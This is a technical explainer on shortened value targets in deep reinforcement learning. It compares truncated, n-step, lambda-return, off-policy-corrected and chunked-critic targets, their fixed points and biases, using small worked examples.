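# Horizon-reduced value targets in deep reinforcement learning: what truncated returns bias and where the bias matters

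## What a value target is and how its horizon is shortened

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes in response and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the step was. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for the parts of the agent that learn. An action's effect on reward may appear only hundreds of steps later, so many of these methods train a network to predict how much reward is still to come. The number the network is trained to predict is called its value target.

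Ideally, a value target would count every later reward. Often it has a reduced horizon, meaning that it counts only the next few rewards and either drops the rest or replaces them with an estimate. Practitioners shorten targets because long sums of random rewards are noisy and slow to collect. Interest in the practice revived in 2025, when *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues) linked it to better use of very large datasets. The effect of a shortened target depends mostly on what replaces the missing rewards and how good that substitute is.

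### States, returns and values

A reinforcement learning problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At time step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the agent takes action $a_t$ and receives reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probabilities that depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. In chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for the winning move and 0 for every other move. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. Some tasks come in episodes that end at a terminal state, which is modeled as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward. Other tasks continue indefinitely.

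The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends and gives more weight to early rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. We can also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step. The expected lifetime is then about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is called the discount horizon.

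That figure is only a rough guide. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the discount horizon is 100 steps, but about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a stricter measure called the effective horizon. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards together can change the return by no more than a chosen $\eta$. For $\eta = 0.01$ and the same discount factor, the effective horizon is 459 steps.

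The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that knows the action values can improve its policy by picking the action with the highest one. In deep reinforcement learning, a network $V$ estimates state values, and training reduces the squared difference $(V(s_t) - y_t)^2$ between its output and a target $y_t$.

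### Monte Carlo returns and one-step bootstrapping

The most direct target is the return itself, $y_t = G_t$. In Monte Carlo estimation, the agent plays the episode to its end, adds up the rewards and trains the network on the sum. This method needs no prior estimates, but the agent has to wait for the episode to end, and the sum is affected by randomness at every step.

At the opposite extreme is one-step temporal-difference learning, which uses a single observed reward:

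$$y_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

In a one-step target, the network's estimate of the next state's value, $V(s_{t+1})$, replaces all later rewards. This is called bootstrapping, because the learner trains one estimate on another. The target is available after one step and is much less noisy than the full return. But any error in $V(s_{t+1})$ enters the target for $s_t$, then the target for the state before it, and so on, so errors can build up over a long chain of states.

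Between these extremes, cut the return after $n$ rewards:

$$G_t = \underbrace{r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1}}_{\text{before the cut}} + \underbrace{\gamma^n G_{t+n}}_{\text{tail}}$$

The tail is the part of the return that is unobserved in a shortened target. Practitioners replace it with zero, an estimate, or a down-weighted version of itself.

### Targets that count the tail as zero

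A purely truncated return stops adding after $h$ rewards, or earlier if the episode ends:

$$G_t^{h} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_{t+h-1}$$

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, call this the fixed-horizon return. Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018), in *TD or not TD*, present the cut as an alternative to discounting: both keep the sum from growing without limit, and with a cut every reward inside the horizon can keep its full weight. (Their sum runs up to and including step $t+\tau$, so a horizon of $\tau$ covers $\tau+1$ rewards. Papers differ by one on this.)

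The simplest way to learn such values is to collect $h$ rewards and add them up. De Asis and colleagues also give a bootstrapped method, which keeps a separate value function for each horizon and trains the one for horizon $h$ on the target $r_t + \gamma V^{h-1}(s_{t+1})$, with $V^0 = 0$ everywhere. The bootstrapped value in this target estimates only the $h-1$ rewards still inside the horizon, so later rewards are ignored, just as they are in the plain sum. Whether a bootstrapped algorithm accounts for rewards beyond the horizon therefore depends on which rewards its bootstrapped value estimates.

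### Targets that estimate the tail

The $n$-step target takes the purely truncated return over $n$ rewards, $G_t^{n}$, and adds the network's value for the state reached after them:

$$G_{t:t+n} = G_t^{n} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

Here $V$ estimates the return from $s_{t+n}$ onward. Setting $n=1$ gives the one-step target, and letting $n$ reach the end of the episode gives the Monte Carlo return.

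Instead of picking one $n$, the learner can average over all of them. The $\lambda$-return does this with weights that shrink geometrically:

$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\left[G_{t:t+1} + \lambda G_{t:t+2} + \lambda^2 G_{t:t+3} + \dots\right]$$

A small $\lambda$ puts most of the weight on short targets. At $\lambda=0$ only the one-step target is left, and at $\lambda=1$ the result is the Monte Carlo return. Murphy also gives a recursive form that shows the mechanism more plainly:

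$$G_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda G_{t+1}^\lambda\right]$$

At every step, the $\lambda$-return takes a share $1-\lambda$ of the remaining future from the value estimate, and the rest depends on what the agent goes on to observe. Training code works with a limited window of $m$ steps, so the average must stop there. In the truncated $\lambda$-return, which *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces to work by Cichosz in 1994, the longest available target $G_{t:t+m}$ takes all the leftover weight, $\lambda^{m-1}$. That target ends in a bootstrapped value, so the truncated return does not treat rewards beyond the window as zero.

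Many readers will know the same idea as generalised advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Their estimator adds up one-step prediction errors:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

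Adding $V(s_t)$ to $\hat{A}_t$ gives the $\lambda$-return. This sum is the usual value target in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy and a value network side by side. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) writes the target in this form.

### Targets that shrink the tail

A lower discount factor shortens the horizon without a sharp cut. Suppose the task specifies $\gamma$ but the learner trains with a smaller $\gamma'$. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, call $\gamma$ the evaluation discount factor and $\gamma'$ the guidance discount factor. The learner's return becomes

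$$G_t^{\gamma'} = r_t + \gamma' r_{t+1} + \gamma'^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

and a reward $k$ steps ahead keeps only a fraction $(\gamma'/\gamma)^k$ of its proper weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma' = 0.95$, a reward 50 steps ahead counts for about 13% of what it should. In practice the learner usually bootstraps as well, with the target $r_t + \gamma' V(s_{t+1})$, but this $V$ is itself a prediction of the more heavily discounted sum.

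Schulman and colleagues distinguish $\gamma$ from $\lambda$, although the two appear as the product $\gamma\lambda$ in the formula for $\hat{A}_t$. Lowering $\gamma$ changes the quantity that the network is supposed to learn. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the target depend more on the network's current estimate of that quantity, without changing the quantity itself. This difference matters for the biases of each target and for its fixed point, the value function that further updates leave unchanged.

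### Episodes that stop at a time limit

The horizon can also shrink by accident. Researchers commonly stop training episodes after a set number of steps $T$; in most of the simulated-robot tasks that Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, used, the limit was 1,000. The rewards that remain before the limit add up to

$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{i} r_{t+i}$$

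This horizon shrinks from 1,000 rewards at the start of the episode to one at the end, whereas the horizon $h$ of a purely truncated return stays fixed.

Whether zero is the right value for the tail depends on why the episode stopped. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that have a time limit from tasks in which the limit only serves to give training more varied starting points. If the task really ends at $T$, there is no later reward and zero is correct. The agent then needs the remaining time as part of its input, because the same position is worth less with two steps left than with two hundred. If the limit exists only for training, the rewards would have continued, and the target should bootstrap from the last state. Pardo and colleagues call failing to do so a common mistake. It turns a task without an end into one with a purely truncated return, usually unintentionally.

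*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard library of training environments, which now explicitly distinguishes "termination", when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, from "truncation", when time runs out. In its example of a racing game, a car that would crash just beyond the finish line loses nothing if the race terminates there, but if the episode is only truncated there, training should favour driving as though the race continued. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for computing targets, makes the same distinction. It sets the next state's value to zero at termination and uses a separately supplied value at truncation. The separate value is necessary because the next entry in the stored data already belongs to another episode.

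The vocabulary is awkward, since a correctly handled truncation in Gymnasium's sense produces a bootstrapped target and not a purely truncated return.

Kernbach and colleagues avoid the estimate by letting episodes run past the nominal limit until the discounted rewards left out are too small to matter. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the tolerance is 1 (the largest possible return is 100), their formula gives 459 extra steps.

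### Whose actions produced the rewards

A learner is on-policy when it learns the value of the policy that is collecting its data. The classic example is SARSA, whose target $r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$ uses the next action that this policy picks. Off-policy learning evaluates or improves one policy with data from another. Q-learning is off-policy because its target $r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$ uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whichever action the agent took. It can therefore learn from data collected by old versions of the policy or by a different policy altogether. In offline learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data.

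A one-step target for $Q(s_t,a_t)$ uses only the reward and next state that followed $a_t$ in the data, so it doesn't matter which policy chose $a_t$. A ten-step target also includes nine rewards that depend on later actions chosen by the old policy that collected the data. If a better policy would have chosen differently, those rewards misrepresent what it would have earned, and the resulting error is called off-policy bias. A longer target therefore relies less on estimated values but more on the old policy's behaviour.

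### Value horizon and policy horizon

Park and colleagues distinguish the value horizon from the policy horizon. The value horizon is the number of successive value updates that link a decision to its outcome. In a task of 4,096 steps, one-step targets need 4,096 updates to carry information from the last state to the first, and 64-step targets need 64. A chunked critic, a value network that scores a short sequence of actions instead of a single one, can shorten the chain of updates in a similar way. The policy horizon is the distance over which a single policy must choose actions. A hierarchy can reduce it by having a high-level policy pick a nearby subgoal and a low-level policy pick the actions that lead there. An $n$-step target shortens the value horizon but doesn't change the policy horizon.

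Distant rewards can still count when the value horizon is shortened in this sense. With 64-step targets, a reward 4,000 steps away can affect the first decision through the chain of value estimates. It could not if the return were simply truncated at 64 steps, because the target would then include no estimate of later rewards.

### Five rewards, and one name for two kinds of target

A small example shows how much the targets can differ. An episode has rewards of 1, 0, 2, 0 and 10 and then terminates. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the return from the first state $s_0$ is 13. The value network, still in training, estimates the values of states $s_1$ to $s_4$ as 9, 8, 7 and 9. All four estimates are too low, because the returns from those states are 12, 12, 10 and 10.

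| Target for $s_0$ | Calculation | Result | In place of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo return | 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 10 | 13 | Nothing is missing |
| Purely truncated return, $h=2$ | 1 + 0 | 1 | Zero |
| One-step target | 1 + 9 | 10 | Estimate for $s_1$ |
| Two-step target | 1 + 0 + 8 | 9 | Estimate for $s_2$ |
| λ-return, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.5·10 + 0.25·9 + 0.125·10 + 0.0625·12 + 0.0625·13 | 10.06 | Weighted mix of estimates |
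| Lower discount factor, $\gamma' = 0.5$ | 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.625 | 2.125 | Down-weighted rewards |
| Time limit of 3 steps, handled as termination | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3 | Zero |
| Time limit of 3 steps, with bootstrapping | 1 + 0 + 2 + 7 | 10 | Estimate for $s_3$ |

Four of these have a nominal horizon of about two steps: the purely truncated return, the two-step target, the λ-return (whose component targets are about two steps long on average) and the lower discount factor (whose discount horizon is two). Their results range from 1 to 10.06. They also respond differently to further training. If the network's value for $s_2$ improves from 8 to the correct 12, the two-step target rises to the exact value, 13, while the purely truncated return stays at 1 however accurate the network becomes. But if the network wrongly valued $s_2$ at 40, the two-step target would be 41, which is further from 13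 than the truncated return is.

The literature nevertheless uses "short-horizon target" for both kinds. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) do so in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their introduction gives $n$-step returns as the example of "short-horizon value targets", but one of their central counterexamples concerns a learner that uses "purely truncated returns" and has no access to rewards beyond the cut. They describe this set-up as consistent with the value-horizon reduction that Park and colleagues study. However, Park and colleagues' $n$-step targets include the term $\gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$, which this learner lacks.

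A proof that dropping the tail selects the wrong policy therefore does not automatically apply to targets that estimate the tail, and good results with $n$-step targets are not evidence that the tail can safely be dropped. If a target drops the tail, the shortened objective should still rank policies as the full return does, or at least agree on the best one. The quality of an $n$-step target depends on how accurate $V(s_{t+n})$ is and, with off-policy data, on which policy chose the actions that produced the $n$ rewards.

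## What each shortened target converges to

Repeated training on a target moves the value estimates toward the target's fixed point. If the fixed point differs from the true values, the difference is a bias that more data and longer training will not remove. When the learner stores one number for each state and action, we can compute this bias exactly, and most of the proofs below assume such a learner. A neural network also adds approximation errors.

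A task with two decisions makes the biases easy to compare. In state $s_0$, action $b$ gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to $s_1$, where a good action gives 10, a bad action gives 0, and both end the episode. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma=1$). The best policy takes $a$ and then the good action, so $a$ is worth 10. The data come from an older policy that took the good action on only 20% of its visits to $s_1$.

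### The bias from dropping the tail

If we split the return at step $h$ and take expectations, the purely truncated return has the value

$$\mathbb{E}[G_t^h \mid s_t=s] = V^\pi(s) - \gamma^h\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_{t+h}) \mid s_t=s]$$

The bias is the discounted value of the state the agent has reached at the cut. In the example, a cut after one reward leaves out the value of $s_1$, which is 10, so $a$ scores 0. Nothing follows $b$, so it keeps its full score of 4 and the learner wrongly prefers it. If both actions had lost the same amount, the learner would still have chosen correctly despite the wrong scores.

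When no reward exceeds $R_{max}$ in absolute value, De Asis and colleagues bound the bias by $\gamma^h R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{max}=1$, truncating the return after 10 steps can omit up to about 90 of a maximum possible 100, and truncating it after 100 steps can omit up to about 37.

Their bootstrapped fixed-horizon method has the same bias, but it prevents value estimates from growing without limit, which can happen when a learner combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data (the deadly triad). Each value function bootstraps only from the one for the next shorter horizon, never from itself, so the targets settle one after another. When the learner also improves its policy, it learns a best action for each horizon. At $s_0$, the best action is $b$ with one step left and $a$ with two.

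A lower discount factor has a fixed point of its own, the value under that discount. Subtracting the two Bellman equations (the one-step recursions that define the values) gives the bias:

$$V_\gamma(s) - V_{\gamma'}(s) = (\gamma-\gamma')\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma'^{\,i}\,\mathbb{E}[V_\gamma(s_{t+i+1}) \mid s_t=s]$$

A lower discount factor reduces the tail a little more at each step instead of cutting it all off at one step. With $\gamma'=0.5$, $a$ scores 5 and still ranks above $b$, but with $\gamma'=0.3$ it scores 3 and ranks below $b$.

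### On-policy n-step targets

Suppose the data come from the policy under evaluation, and the current estimate equals the true value plus an error, $V = V^\pi + e$. The expected $n$-step target is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G_t^n + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})] = V^\pi(s_t) + \gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+n})]$$

The observed rewards and the true part of the bootstrapped value add up to exactly $V^\pi(s_t)$, so the target is off only by the error in the bootstrapped value, multiplied by $\gamma^n$. Each round of updates therefore shrinks the largest error by at least this factor, called the contraction rate, and the only fixed point is the true value function. The choice of $n$ affects how fast the estimates converge and how noisy the targets are.

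At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 10 shrinks to 9.9 after one round of one-step updates and to about 5.3 after one round of 64-step updates. The difference matters more when every round also introduces a new error, for example because the network fits its targets imperfectly. If each round adds at most $\varepsilon$, the errors can accumulate to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^n)$. That is $100\varepsilon$ for one-step targets and about $2.1\varepsilon$ for 64-step targets. This is the bootstrapping error that longer targets are meant to reduce. (Without discounting, $\gamma^n$ equals 1, and the errors disappear only because episodes end in states whose value is known to be zero.)

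The $\lambda$-return is a weighted average of $n$-step targets that all have the fixed point $V^\pi$, so it has the same fixed point for every $\lambda$. Its contraction rate is the same weighted average of $\gamma^n$, or $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$ this is 0.83, about the same as for an 18-step target.

### Uncorrected targets on another policy's data

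Now let a different policy, $\mu$, collect the data. An uncorrected $n$-step target for $Q(s_t,a_t)$ uses the recorded rewards as they are and adds the value of the final state under the learner's policy $\pi$. If we put the true $Q^\pi$ into this target, its expected value is

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[A^\pi(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\big]$$

where $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$ is the advantage. Every recorded action after the first adds its advantage to the target. In the example there is one such action. The good choice at $s_1$ has an advantage of 0 and the bad choice −10, so the data average −8, and the two-step target for $a$ is 10 − 8 = 2. The learner again prefers $b$. The same target would rank $a$ first if more than 40% of the recorded choices at $s_1$ were good.

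When $\pi$ is optimal, no advantage is positive, so the bias can only be downward. If the data policy acts better than $\pi$ at the intermediate steps, the target is too high.

In longer tasks the bias compounds, because the value at the end of the $n$ steps comes from the same biased estimates. Rowland, Dabney and Munos (2019) prove in *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* that the fixed point is the value of a policy that alternates. After the first action, the data policy $\mu$ acts for $n-1$ steps, the learner's policy $\pi$ acts for one, and the cycle repeats. The learner's policy makes every second decision when $n=2$ but only one in 64 when $n=64$, so a longer target brings the learned value closer to that of the data policy.

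For state values, He, Rowland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* that uncorrected training on $\lambda$-returns estimates the value of the data policy itself. By contrast, the one-step target for the action value $Q(s_0,a)$ in the example is unbiased because it uses the best estimated value at $s_1$, which is 10, however rarely the data contain the good action.

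The contraction rate helps explain why uncorrected targets are popular despite their bias. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) notes that this rate is still at most $\gamma^n$, so the estimates approach the wrong fixed point quickly. Rowland and colleagues bound a learner's expected error by the sum of three terms: the noise in a single update, the remaining distance to the fixed point, and the distance from the fixed point to the true value. They also prove that no update based on limited data can keep all three small for every reward function if $\pi$ often visits states that the data tend to miss. Their proof uses two tasks identical except in those states, where one gives the maximum reward and the other the maximum penalty. The data usually look the same in both tasks, so any estimate must be far off in at least one.

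### Importance sampling and Retrace

Importance sampling corrects the bias by reweighting the data. It computes the ratio $\rho = \pi(a|s)/\mu(a|s)$ for each recorded action and multiplies every later reward by the product of the ratios up to that point. If $\pi$ always takes the good action at $s_1$, the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5 for the good action and 0 for the bad one. The two-step target for $a$ is therefore 50 in a fifth of the samples and 0 in the rest, which averages to 10, the correct value under $\pi$.

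The drawback is higher variance. In the example, the standard deviation of a single target rises from 4 to 20. If an episode contained ten such choices in a row, the product of the ratios would be about 9.8 million in one sample out of 9.8 million and zero in the rest. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) warn in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* that the variance can even be infinite in longer problems.

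Munos and colleagues' own method, Retrace, limits the ratios without changing the fixed point. It writes the target as the current estimate plus a weighted sum of prediction errors:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, c_{t+1}\cdots c_{t+i}\;\delta_{t+i}, \qquad \delta_j = r_j + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s_{j+1},a)] - Q(s_j,a_j)$$

The weights, called traces, are $c_j = \lambda\min(1,\rho_j)$, so no ratio above 1 enters the product. Clipping the ratios does not change the fixed point because the weights multiply prediction errors, not raw rewards. When $Q$ equals $Q^\pi$, every prediction error averages to zero, whatever its weight. Munos and colleagues prove that, for any data policy, each round of updates shrinks the largest error in $Q$ to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

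If all estimates in the example start at zero and $\lambda=1$, the first Retrace target for $a$ averages 2, the same as the uncorrected target, because a fifth of the samples contain the 10. Once the learner has learned that the good action at $s_1$ is worth 10, the first prediction error passes that full value to $a$ and the later error is zero, so the estimate for $a$ settles at 10.

The drawback of Retrace is slow convergence. When $\pi$ would never have taken a recorded action, the trace drops to zero and the rest of the episode contributes nothing. Suppose that $\pi$ is deterministic and the recorded action matches its choice with probability 20% at each step. At $\gamma=0.99$, Munos and colleagues' formula then gives a contraction rate of about 0.9875, compared with 0.99 for one-step targets. An on-policy target about 1.25 steps long would have the same rate. *Improving the Efficiency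 of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) adds that a trace cut at one action cannot recover later, even if the rest of the episode would have been useful, and proposes weights that depend on the whole history.

Still, Retrace cuts traces less than tree backup, an older method whose trace coefficients are $\lambda\pi(a|s)$. If the learner and the data policy both choose evenly between two actions, no correction is necessary, yet tree backup halves the trace at every step. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) shows that clipping the importance ratio at 1 removes an exponentially growing factor from the variance, and that Retrace contracts faster than tree backup.

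Clipping can introduce bias. V-trace, a related method for state values, also clips the current action's ratio, and He and colleagues note that this moves the fixed point. Suppose the learner's policy chooses evenly at $s_1$, so the state is worth 5. The ratios are 2.5 for the good action and 0.625 for the bad one. If the larger ratio is clipped to 1, the estimate converges to about 2.9, the solution of $0.2(10-V) + 0.8\cdot0.625\,(0-V) = 0$.

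A correct fixed point helps only if training reaches it. Harutyunyan's $Q(\lambda)$ uses the same prediction errors as Retrace, but with a constant trace $\lambda$ and no ratios. Its fixed point is correct, but Munos and colleagues report that the convergence proof for learning the optimal policy requires $\lambda < (1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, about 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$. *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (Kozuno, Tang and colleagues, 2021) constructs a task with a fixed data policy in which the estimates alternate forever between two value functions, one of which leads to a worse policy.

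### Peng's Q(λ) and deliberate compromises

Peng's $Q(\lambda)$ averages uncorrected $n$-step targets with the weights of the $\lambda$-return. Kozuno and colleagues prove that with a fixed data policy $\mu$, it converges to the value of the best policy of the form $\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\pi$, which follows $\mu$ with probability $\lambda$ at each step and otherwise follows $\pi$, where $\pi$ can be any policy. In the example, such a policy takes the good action at $s_1$ with probability $1-0.8\lambda$, so the value of $a$ is $10-8\lambda$. The learner correctly chooses $a$ at $\lambda=0.5$, where this value is 6, but chooses $b$ at $\lambda=0.9$, where it is 2.8.

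The bias disappears if the data policy follows the learned policy closely enough. Kozuno and colleagues analyse a data policy that moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the learner's current best policy after each update. If $\alpha$ is at least $1-\lambda$, the learned policy converges to an optimal one, and its errors are multiplied by $1-\alpha+\alpha\gamma$ at each update. For $\lambda=0.9$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is 0.999, so convergence is slow. An agent that continually collects new data may approximately meet the condition, but a learner with a fixed dataset cannot because its data policy never changes.

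Peng's method also needs no ratios, which helps in robot control, where actions are continuous and the policy is often deterministic. With a deterministic policy, the recorded action almost never exactly matches the policy's choice, so Retrace cuts the trace immediately.

The table compares these targets in the example. All estimates start at zero, and the learner's policy takes the good action at $s_1$.

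| Target for $a$ | Average in the first update | Standard deviation of one sample | Fixed point | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely truncated, $h=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $b$ |
| One-step | 0 | 0 | 10 | $a$ |
| Uncorrected two-step | 2 | 4 | 2 | $b$ |
| Two-step with importance sampling | 10 | 20 | 10 | $a$ |
| Retrace, $\lambda=1$ | 2 | 4 | 10 | $a$ |
| Peng's $Q(\lambda)$, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1 | 2 | 6 | $a$ |

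A task with only two decisions favors the one-step target, which needs one extra update and has no noise. In a long task, the one-step target would need many more updates, each with new approximation errors.

Some methods are biased by design. Rowland and colleagues apply Retrace to a mixture that follows $\pi$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\mu$ otherwise, which makes the traces longer. They prove that if each state has a single best action under $Q^\pi$, some mixture with $\alpha$ below 1 still gives the same best actions. In the example, any $\alpha$ above 0.25 is enough. A policy proposed by He and colleagues follows $\pi$ for a random number of steps and then returns to $\mu$. Its value is also biased, but they show that if $\pi$ improves on $\mu$ locally, acting greedily on that value gives a policy at least as good as $\mu$. In a finite problem, repeating the process with exact values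 reaches an optimal policy. Their proof covers policies that return to $\mu$ permanently. Whether it extends to policies that switch back and forth is an open problem.

### Chunked critics and open-loop consistency

Because a chunked critic scores a whole sequence of actions, it can use several recorded rewards without averaging over what the data policy happened to do next. For a chunk of $k$ actions, the update is

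$$Q(s_t, a_t,\dots,a_{t+k-1}) \leftarrow r_t + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k \max_{a'_1,\dots,a'_k} Q(s_{t+k}, a'_1,\dots,a'_k)$$

In the example, "$a$, then good" scores 10 and "$a$, then bad" scores 0. The learner picks the sequence that scores 10, even though it is rare in the data. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) calls this update unbiased because the critic receives exactly the actions that produced the rewards.

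That holds only if the recorded actions did not depend on what happened within the chunk. Suppose $a$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_1'$ with equal probability, and the good action is "left" in $s_1$ and "right" in $s_1'$. Suppose also that the data now come from a policy that observes the state and always chooses the good action. Every recorded "$a$, left" earned 10, so the critic's estimate for it is 10. But an agent that commits to "$a$, left" in advance reaches $s_1'$ half the time, where "left" is the wrong action, so it earns 5 on average.

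*Decoupled Q-chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) measures this problem with a condition called open-loop consistency. Executing a sequence of actions open-loop means carrying it out without looking at the states in between. From each state in the data, the condition compares what the data policy went on to experience with what would happen if an agent drew a recorded action sequence and executed it open-loop. The data are weakly $\varepsilon$-open-loop consistent if the total variation distance between the two distributions of states and actions is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step within the chunk, and the same bound holds for the distributions of the final state. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the left–right example it is 0.5.

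Strong consistency also requires that, for each recorded action sequence, the distribution of states in the data be within $\varepsilon$ of the distribution an agent would produce by executing that sequence open-loop. In a deterministic environment, both conditions hold with $\varepsilon=0$ because the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows. This is why the critic's score of 10 was exact in the original example.

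Weak consistency is enough to bound the bias in the value of imitating the data. Let $\hat V$ be the value learned by averaging over the recorded chunks, and $V$ what an agent would really earn by drawing chunks from the same distribution and executing them open-loop. With rewards between 0 and 1,

$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^k\big)}$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, chunks of five actions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 17 out of a maximum return of 100. Li, Park and Levine show that the bound is tight for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5 by constructing tasks that reach it exactly, both with learned values that are too high and with ones that are too low. In the task where the learned value is too high, chance determines which of two actions gives a reward at each step. The data policy sees the state and always picks the rewarded action.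 An agent executing chunks sometimes picks the other one, and if it does so at the end of a chunk, it enters a state that never gives a reward again.

Longer chunks do not always reduce the worst-case bound. They shrink $\gamma^k$, which lowers the bound, but $\varepsilon$ usually grows with $k$ because there is more time for something unexpected to happen. Li, Park and Levine show that if the environment departs from deterministic behaviour with probability $p$ per step, any data from it are weakly consistent with $\varepsilon = 3(1-(1-p)^{k-1})$. For $p=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, putting this into the bound gives about 20 for chunks of five and about 25 for chunks of 25.

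### Rare successes and the weak condition

Q-learning searches the recorded chunks for the one with the highest score, rather than only imitating the data. The weak condition limits only an average over chunks, so a rare chunk can have a completely wrong score and hardly affect that average.

Adding a third action, $d$, to $s_0$ in the original example shows how. Taking $d$ gives no reward and leads to a lucky state 1% of the time and to a dud otherwise. Pressing a button then gives a reward of 12 in the lucky state and nothing in the dud. The data policy takes $d$ in 10% of episodes and presses the button only in the lucky state, so every recorded "$d$, press" has a reward of 12. The critic scores this chunk above "$a$, then good", and the learner chooses it, even though its real value is 0.12.

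These data are weakly consistent with $\varepsilon\approx0.002$ because successes with $d$ are so rare, but they badly fail the strong condition. Given the sequence "$d$, press", the data always contain the lucky state, while open-loop execution reaches it 1% of the time, so the distance is 0.99. The environment is almost deterministic, but this does not help. The one-step target avoids the mistake because it averages over the states that follow $d$ and values the action at 0.12. The uncorrected two-step target does the same, although it still wrongly prefers $b$ to $a$.

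Li, Park and Levine prove the general result that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there are a task and a weakly consistent dataset for which the learned chunked policy falls short of the optimum by almost half of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the most that rewards after the first step can add up to. This can happen even when the dataset includes the optimal chunks.

Strong consistency restores a guarantee. If the learner's data and the data that an optimal policy would produce are both strongly $\varepsilon$-consistent, and the dataset contains the optimal policy's chunks, the learned policy loses at most

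$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{2}{1-(1-2\varepsilon)\gamma^k}+\frac{1}{1-(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^k}\right]$$

The bound does not depend on how often the data contain good behaviour, but it allows large losses in random environments. With $\gamma=0.99$, chunks of five and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it allows a loss of about 46 out of 100, and Li, Park and Levine show that some tasks come arbitrarily close to the limit.

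An agent can also use a chunked critic without committing to whole chunks, by taking only the first action of the best chunk and then choosing again. In the left–right example this recovers the full 10, because the agent sees which state it has reached before its second choice. Li, Park and Levine prove that this policy is near-optimal if the data are a mixture of sources, including an optimal policy, and outcomes vary little both within each source after a given first action and across the whole dataset after a given chunk. The left–right data meet both requirements exactly, but the lucky-state data do not, because the outcome after $d$ is either 12 or nothing. Choosing again doesn't help there, because the agent has already taken $d$.

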